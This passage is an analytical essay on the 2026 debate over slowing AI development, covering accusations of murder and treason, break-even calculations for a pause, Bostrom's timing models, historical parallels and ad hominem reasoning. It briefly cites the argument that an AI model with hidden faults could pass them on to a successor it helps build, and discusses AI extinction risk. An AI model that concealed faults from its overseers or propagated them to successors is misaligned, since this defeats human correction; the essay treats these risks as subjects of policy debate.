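The opposite accusation became much more common in September 2026, largely because of what developers said about themselves. Coxon wrote in his resignation posts that "no other human activity poses this level of danger" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, added that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a similar debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast the race could safely go.

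The next day, 9 September, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Anthropic's staff were claiming to build a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. In an older post, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller calls developers "reckless and evil" and "traitors to our species". A commenter on that post wrote that most people at the big AI companies are contributing to "the worst atrocity in human history".

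None of these critics uses the word "murderer". Coxon speaks of gambling, and Newport and Miller both speak of recklessness. To match Andreessen's accusation, a critic would have to argue as follows:

1. Building frontier AI carries a chance of killing everyone.
2. Developers know this.
3. The people they put at risk have not consented.
4. Knowingly exposing people to such a chance is murder.

The size of the chance is the most disputed part. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, and nobody has a way to measure the true figure. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent or threaten human existence, but his accusation mostly concerns what developers believe. Someone who points a gun at a crowd and pulls the trigger, thinking the gun is loaded, has done something terrible even if the chamber is empty. The accusation therefore applies more strongly to developers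 who admit the danger than to a colleague who sincerely thinks it is zero, whom critics could accuse only of failing to find out.

Newport thinks the dangerous systems are a narrow class of agents that run for long periods without supervision, with hacking tools and few limits on what they may do. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI could stop working on these with almost no effect on their projected revenue. If he is right, hardly any patients would lose a treatment as a result, and the charge that slowing AI down is murder would not apply. Many safety advocates would disagree with him, because they expect the danger to come from general capability, which also makes a model useful in a laboratory.

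The claim about consent is easier to establish. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses the companies of deploying dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people", and nobody has held a vote. But governments and companies impose small risks on people all the time, by licensing power stations or flying aircraft over towns. The lack of consent matters more as the risk grows, so the complaint partly depends on the disputed number.

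### What "murder" adds to "causes deaths"

Suppose the street from the earlier example votes for its speed bumps. Ambulances now take a few seconds longer, and over enough years someone will probably die who would otherwise have lived. The residents foresaw this when they voted. Hardly anyone would call them murderers, even if the bumps turned out to be a mistake.

The most obvious reason is intent. Under English law, a murderer must have intended to kill or cause serious injury. The residents wanted slower cars, and they would be delighted if every ambulance still arrived in time. Supporters of a pause would be delighted if nobody died waiting for a cure. Developers don't intend extinction either, since it would kill them and their families. On both sides the deaths are at most foreseen, which most people consider less bad than intending them.

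A second difference is between doing harm and allowing it. A supporter of a pause might say that it merely lets people die of diseases they already have. This is a fair defence of a company that decides not to build something, but a weaker one of a government that forbids others to build it. If you hold back a swimmer on her way to a drowning child, you have done more than fail to save the child. Andreessen's phrase "prevented from existing" captures this, and critics who treat a ban as mere inaction miss it. However, the swimmer endangers nobody else. If the only rescue boat carried forty passengers who had never agreed to go out in a storm, keeping it in the harbour could be right even though the child drowns.

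This distinction counts against developers, because they would have built the thing that killed people. They often reply that a less careful company would have built it anyway. That reduces the difference any one developer makes, but few people accept it as an excuse in other settings. For example, a getaway driver is still guilty if the gang had another driver available.

People also react differently to victims they can identify. The victims of a slowdown would be some of the millions of people who die every year, and nobody could say which ones, even afterwards. Anyone can name victims of extinction, starting with themselves, but extinction may never happen. Neither case fits the usual picture of a murder, with a known victim and a death that has already occurred. An alignment researcher at OpenAI made a related point under Miller's post after other commenters brought up the Nazi official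 Adolf Eichmann, objecting that Eichmann directed the killing of millions in the real world, not in a hypothetical future.

Recklessness is a better name for the accusation against developers. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 draft on which many American states have based their criminal law, defines it as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". A reckless killing is normally manslaughter under the code, but it is murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. Statements like Hubinger's are good evidence that some developers are conscious of a risk, and 10% is certainly substantial, but they don't establish whether the risk is justifiable. A surgeon who operates with a one-in-ten chance of killing the patient is not reckless if the patient has agreed and would soon die otherwise. A government that imposed a pause could also be reckless if it knew that many people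 would die and never asked whether the extra safety was worth it.

So both accusations come down to whether the benefits justify the deaths, which is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### When would a pause save more lives than it costs?

A simple calculation compares the people who die because a pause delays AI with the people whom it saves by making extinction less likely. A pause breaks even when the two are equal:

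Break-even cut in extinction risk = (deaths per year × share AI would avert × years of delay) ÷ people alive

Suppose, for illustration, that 8.2 billion people are alive, 60 million die each year, and AI would prevent 5% of those deaths. A one-year pause would then result in 3 million deaths that AI would have prevented, or about 0.04% of the population. To save as many lives in expectation, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.96%.

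The 5% should be the share of deaths that AI would prevent once it was in full use. If a pause delays all medical progress by a year, the total loss is the number of lives AI would save in one year of full use, even if it saves few people at first. The loss would be smaller if researchers caught up afterwards.

| Assumption | Lives lost to the delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk (percentage points) |
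|---|---|---|
| AI averts 1% of deaths, one-year delay | 0.6 million | 0.007 |
| AI averts 5%, cures arrive three months late | 0.75 million | 0.009 |
| AI averts 5%, one-year delay | 3 million | 0.04 |
| AI averts 25%, one-year delay | 15 million | 0.18 |
| AI averts 5%, ten-year delay | 30 million | 0.37 |
| AI averts all deaths, one-year delay | 60 million | 0.73 |

These are small numbers for anyone who agrees with Hubinger. Even in the last row, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it removed about a thirteenth of a 10% risk. But someone who puts the total risk of extinction at 0.01% has to reject the one-year pause in the third row, because it would need to remove more than the total risk to be worthwhile.

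The calculation also assumes that a pause makes people safer, and it might not. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced abruptly once the pause ended. If a pause raised the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, 8.2 million people would die on average, in addition to the 3 million.

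Suppose a one-year pause would either lower the risk by half a percentage point, because researchers used the time well, or raise it by the same amount, because a careless rival took the lead. If AI would avert 5% of deaths, or 3 million a year, the pause breaks even when the chance that it lowers the risk is about 54%. If AI would avert no deaths, the figure would be 50%, so the 3 million deaths make surprisingly little difference. They matter far more if the pause could change the risk by only 0.05 points in either direction, because the break-even chance is then about 87%.

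Andreessen and the developers' critics are therefore both relying on estimates of how many deaths AI would avert, how likely it is to kill everyone, and how much a slowdown would change that likelihood. Depending on those estimates, a pause either kills or saves millions of people on balance. The two sides can't both be right about which, but they could both be wrong to call the other side killers. Someone who calls an opponent a murderer acts as if everyone shared their estimates and the opponent had chosen the deaths anyway.

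### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom has done the most detailed published work on when to develop superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count. His conclusions surprised many readers because he was known for stressing how much humanity's long-term future matters. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. He points out that waiting isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

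His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it, and about 1,400 if it is built and they survive, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

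Governments considering a pause are not choosing between now and never, so Bostrom's next model is more relevant. It asks how long to wait while safety research makes the technology less dangerous. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the chance of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the formula gives a negative number, waiting is a mistake. Suppose p is 10%. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to launch at once. If it halves the risk every year, the best choice is to wait about a year and a half, by which time the risk has fallen to about 3.4%.

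Bostrom's model makes waiting look more harmful than it is because it gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, a simplification chosen to produce an average of 40 remaining years. Among 8.2 billion people, that rate would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own daily figure. Most people face a low risk for decades and a high one in old age. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk from AI each year, putting the actual death rate in the formula changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting nearly five years. This is a rough check, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it shows that the case for haste is sensitive to the model's details. In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

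In his later models, caring less about the distant future or being averse to gambling with one's life usually favours a longer wait, while a better quality of life after superintelligence favours a shorter one. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous, because they can then study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Amodei gave a similar reason for thinking that a pause was premature in 2023 but that extra time is valuable now.

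Bostrom's analysis conflicts with Andreessen's claim that "any" deceleration will cost lives. Bostrom counts only people now alive and assumes enormous medical benefits from AI. Even so, he finds that a short, well-timed pause often gives people longer lives on average. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's whole approach. Bostrom leaves out future generations, although many people alive today care about them. Counting them would lower the break-even point. If a pause also protected as many future people as are alive now, for instance, it would need to reduce the risk by only half as much. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which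 a surgeon would have to obtain. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he suggests that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

Consent is a difficulty for supporters of a pause as well. Bostrom notes that old, ill or poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while young and comfortable people have less reason to hurry. A 30-year-old who votes for a ten-year delay is accepting a risk that falls mainly on 80-year-olds. A majority might be entitled to make that decision, as it does when it sets speed limits or the rules for approving drugs. But it isn't clear how people would vote if they were told that patients might die waiting. The American polls in which more than six in ten people said that AI was moving too fast did not mention this.

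## What is claimed when supporters of AI limits are called communists or traitors?

A communist wants the community or the state to own factories, land and other businesses, and a traitor helps a country's enemies. Critics of an AI slowdown have used these words, or related ones, to explain why people want one, though neither word describes a view about AI. The related terms are easier to document than "communist" itself. Well-known opponents of AI limits have mostly spoken of socialism, central planning or world government, while the president of the United States has used the word "traitor".

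### From "zombie ideas" to "approved comrades"

The best-known link to communism is in Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He blamed opposition to technology on "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism, disastrous then and now", and put socialism and central planning on the same list of enemies as "existential risk". He didn't say which ideas came from communism, and the claim is hard to believe for some of them, such as "risk management", which banks practise to protect their profits. He described the people who hold these ideas as "captured" and in need of help.

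The Dossier, a site that campaigns against a slowdown, comes closer to labelling people. Its *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers* (May 2026) lists "a Socialist senator" and the Chinese Communist Party among those making the same demand. The senator is Bernie Sanders, who calls himself a democratic socialist, so the word is accurate. But the list also includes Steve Bannon, who is not a socialist. Elsewhere the site writes that safety advocates would restrict AI to "a tiny number of approved comrades" and accuses them of wanting to surrender American sovereignty to "international committees and Chinese government bureaucrats". The usual word for that second charge is "globalist". In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes a wave of accounts on X that accused people who warn about AI of promoting "left-wing or globalist agendas", and argues that industry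 insiders were amplifying them.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, uses milder words and gives more of an argument. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, reports his view that competition between several laboratories spreads power out and makes an "Orwellian" outcome less likely. Three months later he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors (Roytburg, 2025). In August 2026 he attacked a proposed body to test models before release, which he said Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted "pure regulatory capture" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). Regulatory capture means that firms shape the rules that govern them to keep competitors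 out and make money, a motive that fits poorly with the charge of communism.

### Trump's posts of 14 September 2026

On the Monday after Amodei called for pacing, Trump published a series of posts on Truth Social. The first described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and added that "the only one that is happy about it is China". It ended: "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'* quotes the post at length.

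Trump didn't say who the traitors were. His complaint covered data centres as well as AI, so he could have meant anyone from Amodei to a farmer who doesn't want a data centre nearby. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* took "treasonists" to mean supporters of a slowdown.

In later posts, Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "HOAX" and himself the "Hoax Buster". He attributed this and earlier hoaxes to "Radical Left Dumocrats", according to NDTV Profit's *Trump’s AI Message*. In another post, he called people who warn about AI and data centres "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and predicted they would turn out to be working for people who did not have America's interests at heart (Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*).

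Concern about AI was shared by Republicans as well as the "radical left". Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, told a television audience that AI poses "a catastrophic risk". The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was working with Democrats on a bill about the worst dangers. China did not seem happy with Amodei's plan, which its *Global Times* attacked as an attempt to hold China back. That doesn't settle what Beijing privately hoped for, because a government can denounce a plan that would benefit it.

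Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, also gave incompatible reasons for suspecting AI companies' requests for regulation, since the same rules can't both bankrupt the large firms and protect them. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes Trump asking when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance said that the requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", which The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* took to mean that large firms wanted an advantage over their competitors.

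Accusations like these matter more when they come from someone who can order investigations. On 16 September the Justice Department warned that people who demonstrate on behalf of a foreign power without registering face up to five years in prison. Hampton (2026) notes in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* that the warning named nobody, did not mention AI and affirmed the right to free speech. In June Senator Tom Cotton had asked the department to investigate a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party" that he believed was behind opposition to data centres. The investor Kevin O'Leary made a similar claim about opponents of his planned data centre in Utah, then admitted he had "no evidence". Two of the groups he named sued him.

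Even if limits on AI would help China, the claim that their supporters work for China needs separate evidence, because people can support a policy that benefits a country without working for that country. Arguing for a pause is also not treason under American law, which defines treason as making war on the United States or giving its enemies aid and comfort.

### The case that limits concentrate power

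A serious argument related to these labels is that limits on computing power, licences for models and international treaties would all give a few officials or companies too much control over AI. This argument doesn't depend on the loyalty of the people who support such measures.

Anyone who enforces a limit on AI training has to know who owns the chips and what they are doing with them. The draft treaty that Nate Soares's institute published in November 2025, for example, would limit training to 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outside experts think GPT-4 required. It would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly half a million dollars, to keep their chips in declared, monitored facilities. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, thinks enforcement could not stop there. He expects chips that report on their users,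 inspectors in every chip factory and eventually checks on ordinary processors too, because someone could train a dangerous model on those.

Better algorithms make this worse. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year, which is close to some published estimates. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, which is under the treaty's limit. The authorities would then have to keep lowering the limit, and so watch more and more people, or restrict research on algorithms. The draft treaty does restrict such research, which means the state would be controlling ideas as well as machines.

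Licensing raises a different problem. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a halt to building AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet several conditions. One is that the government "shall review and approve artificial intelligence products before those products are released", to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and don't threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". The Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'* objects that the bill names no agency and defines none of these terms. An official who disliked a model's answers about elections could block its release without banning it, by never approving it. Even honest officials could accidentally favour large companies. The Blaze (2026) points out that established firms can absorb the cost of compliance and influence common standards more easily than new ones.

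A treaty could put some of these powers outside voters' control. Greenfield (2026), in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, quotes the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which wants a global organisation with "exclusive control over all potentially dangerous AI research, facilities, and source materials". The Blaze adds that the First Amendment does not bind foreign governments, so a shared regime could bring their speech restrictions into American AI.

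Trump's conduct is some of the best evidence for this argument, and it gives anyone he calls a traitor good reason to worry about what he would do with a licensing office. He boasted in September that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. According to TechRadar, the White House had earlier tried and failed to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for military purposes and mass surveillance.

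### How supporters of limits reply

Supporters of limits can most easily answer the communist label itself. The government approves new medicines and aircraft before companies can sell them, yet drug and aircraft makers remain private businesses with shareholders. Sacks compares the proposed AI body to the agencies that do this and complains that they take years, but a law could partly address that by setting a deadline for each review. The original Baruch Plan went much further than licensing and would have put all dangerous atomic work under an international authority. But a Wall Street financier, Bernard Baruch, presented it in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

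Andreessen has a better argument than the label suggests. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that central planners fail because knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers, and prices bring it together. A regulator deciding when a model is safe faces this problem, because the developers know more about the model. But prices mainly reflect what buyers and sellers want. If a model puts people at risk who never bought it, their losses don't show up in its price, so the market gives the developer too little reason to be careful. Economists of most persuasions accept this as a reason for some regulation, though not for any particular rule.

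Supporters of limits also reply that power is already concentrated. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Sacks by asking whether "unelected private companies" don't already have the power to censor, surveil and control citizens. If superintelligence is possible, whoever controls the first one could have more power than any regulator. Sacks's answer is competition, which works only as long as no laboratory gets far ahead. People outside the right also fear concentrated power. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future wants new laws that address harm without "entrenching the largest players".

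A government could monitor the largest data centres without surveilling anyone's laptop, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a handful of companies design and manufacture nearly all of them. Safety advocates are not the only people who support monitoring chips. In May 2025 Senator Cotton, who had attributed opposition to data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, introduced a bill to require location verification for exported AI chips, to prevent smuggling to China.

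This reply is convincing for a pause of a year or so, but it weakens over time because the number of chips needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. A law would answer part of the objection if it set its limits in the text, let companies appeal to a court and expired unless Congress renewed it. Supporters of a permanent worldwide ban cannot offer an expiry date, so they have to argue that the danger is great enough to justify lasting surveillance.

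### Accused of helping China for selling chips

Opponents of a slowdown have faced the same accusation. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Sacks, who warned that testing AI models would let China win, has defended selling China some chips. In late 2025, when Trump decided to allow sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, Bannon accused Sacks and Huang of serving the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei made a milder criticism in January 2026, when he likened such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

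Both sides are predicting how a policy would change China's position relative to America's. Huang could be wrong about chips, and Amodei about pacing, without either being disloyal. Evidence about smuggling, Chinese chip production and the gap between the two countries' models would be relevant to both predictions.

### The Oppenheimer hearing of 1954

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In October 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised against an urgent programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the programme anyway. In 1953 a former congressional official wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his access to secret information. The charges against him covered both his friendships with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

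The hearing lasted about four weeks in the spring of 1954. A panel of three found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his access, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission upheld the result by four votes to one, but based its decision on his character and associations. He never advised the government on secret matters again. In 2022 the US energy secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

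The Oppenheimer hearing made it riskier for scientists to give advice. It came four years after Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, too late to change it, but every scientist with a security clearance could see that a technical opinion might one day become evidence of disloyalty. Nobody can count the opinions that scientists then kept to themselves. Some still spoke out. Nearly 500 people at Oppenheimer's old laboratory signed a protest, and scientists helped bring about the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963.

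Silencing people is harder in the AI debate than it was in the nuclear one. The government controlled almost everything about nuclear weapons, and the argument of 1949 took place in secret, so taking away Oppenheimer's clearance removed him from the discussion. Coxon, by contrast, spoke to more than 100 million people without anyone's permission. Oppenheimer's accusers in 1954 also had more evidence than Trump has produced. Soviet spies had worked at Oppenheimer's laboratory, and he admitted lying to security officers about an approach from a friend. The failed attempt to label Anthropic a security risk is closer to the Oppenheimer case than any of the posts are, because the government tried to use its official powers.

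### The campaign against "socialized medicine"

Starting in 1945, President Truman asked Congress for national health insurance. The American Medical Association called it "socialized medicine". It charged its members $25 each, hired a firm of political consultants and spent about $1.5 million in 1949, a record for lobbying at the time. One of its pamphlets quoted Lenin as calling socialized medicine "the keystone to the arch of the Socialist State". Librarians at the Library of Congress could not find the quotation in Lenin's works.

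The label misdescribed the plan. Truman wanted public insurance to pay private doctors, whereas Britain had just taken most of its hospitals into state ownership. Congress never passed the plan, partly because of the AMA's campaign, but also because many employers had begun to offer insurance and conservative Democrats were opposed. Reformers then narrowed their aim to insuring the elderly, and in 1961 the AMA distributed a record on which Ronald Reagan warned that this, too, was socialism. Congress passed Medicare, which insures people 65 and older, in 1965.

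Unlike the hearing, this campaign was public, and nobody lost the right to reply. But it harmed discussion because supporters had to keep denying they were socialists when they could have been arguing about costs. Behind the label, the AMA also had a reasonable worry that a government that paid doctors would end up controlling them. It was partly right, since Medicare now sets the fees it pays for most treatments. In 1949, a debate about who should set fees, and how, would have been more useful than one about socialism.

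Accusations of helping a rival are more relevant to AI limits than they were to government health insurance, because slowing American AI could well strengthen China, while nobody seriously thought that insuring American pensioners would strengthen the Soviet army. The two debates also differ in whether a mistake can be corrected later. In 1965 Congress passed part of what it had refused in 1949, although people had gone without care in the meantime. Safety advocates think that an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to pass the law later.

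## When is doubt about an opponent's motives a fair argument?

When Trump predicted that people who warn about AI would turn out to be working for hostile interests, he questioned their motives instead of answering their criticism. People on every side of the debate do the same when they point to an opponent's shares, donors or publicist. Doubting motives can be fair if the opponent wants listeners to take their word for something. But if the opponent has given reasons, the shares and donors have little bearing on whether those reasons are good.

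### Testimony and argument

Testimony relies on listeners' trust in the speaker, while an argument gives reasons they can check for themselves. On the street that was deciding about speed bumps, a resident might report that a car passed her window at 60 miles an hour last night. Nobody else saw it, so it matters whether she is honest and whether bumps would raise the price of a house she is about to sell. If she shows her neighbours the council's speed readings instead, the sale hardly matters, because they can read the figures themselves.

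Most people in the AI debate offer both testimony and argument. Coxon gave testimony about his colleagues when he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone. Hubinger's 10% estimate is also testimony, because it is a personal judgement. But the claim that a model with hidden faults could pass them on to the successor it helps build is an argument, so anyone can look for a weak step in it.

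Testimony matters more in AI policy than in most policy debates because companies keep their most capable models to themselves for months before release. When Amodei says how dangerous the next models might be, outsiders ask about his motives partly because they can't inspect his evidence. Reports from the outside evaluators he proposed would help, since those evaluators would have less to gain.

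*Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* (2006) says that logic textbooks have usually treated every attack on a speaker as irrelevant to what the speaker said, a view its title rejects. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) think such attacks can be legitimate when hard evidence runs out and people have to rely on witnesses or authorities. Courts let lawyers question a witness's honesty for the same reason.

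### Three fallacies about motive

"Ad hominem" is Latin for "against the person". A circumstantial ad hominem uses a speaker's circumstances to attack what they say. The philosopher Douglas Walton preferred a narrow sense, in which the speaker's conduct has to conflict with their words. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) gives the example of a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The wider sense also covers the charge that a speaker has something to gain.

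Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing in The Blaze, makes the narrow kind of attack when he calls Amodei's hypocrisy "staggering" because Anthropic sells frontier models while its chief executive warns of disaster. Walton suggests asking whether the conflict between words and actions is real, whether the speaker can explain it, and whether the speaker's case depends on personal credibility. He also asks whether the critic concludes that the claim is false or only that the speaker is less credible. Anthropic's usual explanation is that someone less careful would otherwise build such models first. Listeners may find this too convenient and trust Amodei less, but they can't conclude that AI is safe.

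Poisoning the well goes further by portraying someone as so biased or dishonest that nothing they say deserves a hearing. Walton (2006), in *Poisoning the Well*, calls it a tactic to silence an opponent. Wilcox comes close when he writes that Anthropic "has no business lecturing America" about responsible AI, which would rule out even its good arguments. A safety advocate who refused to listen to anyone who owns shares in AI companies would make the same mistake.

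Some people are open to a personal attack whatever they say. Krabbe and Walton imagine Wilma, who argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated. Bob replies that she sits on the board of a coal company. If she had called acid rain a serious problem, he could have accused her of contributing to it. AI executives are in the same position, because critics can dismiss their warnings as marketing and attribute their reassurances to greed. Krabbe and Walton think that Bob's remark is fair, especially if Wilma had concealed her position, but that it only obliges her to support her claim better. If she cited an independent investigation, for instance, Bob would have to respond to it.

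The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from. IU Pressbooks' *Arguments X* reserves the term for claims from institutions, such as newspapers, rather than individuals. *Whose AI?* (Roth, 2026) describes a case in which people could easily commit it. A risk-management company counted about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026, some of them aimed at Americans. Roth worries that officials will use such findings to dismiss opposition at home, which was widespread. In a March Gallup poll, 71% of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre where they live, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. A complaint about data centres' water use could be true even if it started in Beijing, because its origin doesn't affect how much water they use.

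### How far should a motive lower belief?

Walton's general test, as Scientific American describes it, is whether the facts about the person are relevant to the conclusion, but this doesn't settle how much those facts matter. Lumer, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, objects that many of the patterns of reasoning Walton accepted are unreliable guides to true belief. Calculating probabilities can partly show how much weight the facts deserve.

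Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real. A disinterested expert would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Out of 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 200, and the expert warns in 180 of them. It isn't real in the other 800, and the expert warns in 80 of those. So 180 of the 260 warnings are correct, and a listener who hears one should now think there is about a 69% chance that the danger is real.

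Now suppose the speaker gains from regulation and so warns 60% of the time when there is no danger. There are then 480 false warnings and 180 true ones, so belief in the danger rises only to about 27%. The table adds two more speakers.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Gains from regulation | 90% | 60% | 27% |
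| Warns just as often either way | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Loses by warning | 50% | 2% | 86% |

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for Amodei or anyone else. But the table shows that a motive can remove most of a warning's weight without making the warning evidence of safety. Even the speaker in the third row leaves a listener's belief at 20%. A listener who reasons that there is nothing to fear because a company would profit from fear has gone too far.

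The third row also fits an honest fanatic. Someone who would predict disaster regardless of the evidence is no more informative than someone a company pays to predict it. So the labels "cult member" and "shill", if true, would reduce the value of a person's testimony equally, even though they make opposite claims about that person's honesty. Neither would affect an argument that listeners can check.

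Reassurance works the same way. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of danger, and a disinterested expert says there is none. If the expert would say so 90% of the time when there is no danger and 10% of the time when there is, the listener's estimate falls to about 3%. If the speaker instead profits from fast development, and would say so 90% of the time when there is no danger and 60% of the time when there is, the estimate falls only to about 14%.

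### The charge that warnings are good for business

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

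One way to test a charge of regulatory capture, without having to know a company's motives, is to read the rules it supports and see whom they would burden. California's SB 53, which Anthropic backed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is evidence against the claim that it was meant to crush start-ups. On the other hand, Anthropic wants tight limits on chip exports and refused to sign the open letter defending open-weight models, which some of its competitors depend on.

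Sacks returned to the subject when Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing in September 2026. He answered "go ahead", as ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports. He argued that if the companies thought their unreleased models were dangerous, they could slow down without a law. If they refused to, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or else "an election-season psyop". This is better than poisoning the well, because Sacks told the companies what they could do to change his mind. In November Anthropic took a small step of this kind by delaying the training of its next flagship model.

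But a refusal wouldn't have shown what Sacks said it would. A fishing crew can sincerely want a limit on everyone's catch and still keep fishing until there is one, because if they stopped alone they would lose their living without saving the fish. An AI company that fears its rivals will overtake it could reason the same way. Slowing down alone would be some evidence that the company believes its own warnings, but not slowing down is only weak evidence that it is lying.

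Sacks also argued that the companies' motives weren't "purely altruistic", because they would face enormous legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. This is probably true, but it supports the warnings more than it undermines them. A company fears liability for an attack only if it thinks its models could help cause one. Fear of liability therefore leads companies to warn mainly when there is a danger, whereas a company that wanted to hold back competitors would have just as much reason to warn if AI were harmless.

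Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the September proposals "self-serving". According to Asianet Newsable, he argued that a slowdown protects the leading companies just as competitors are catching up. He also thought that talk of danger provides "hype & puffery" for companies that are about to sell shares, and he doubted that current technology amounts to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Only the last point is about AI, and if he is right about it, there may be little to fear from today's systems, whatever Amodei's motives are.

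Burry was right that Anthropic, which listed its shares two months later, had a lot to gain. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* replies that the company had been warning about catastrophe for years before it could sell shares to the public. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing and said that the focus on safety made this an "ill-advised moment" for one. Burry thought the delay also supported his theory, because it makes AI look so powerful that it needs extraordinary precautions. If both listing and not listing count as signs of hype, neither is evidence of it. Burry also has his own preferences about the outcome, since TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026) reports that he hoped a crash would stop both companies from going public.

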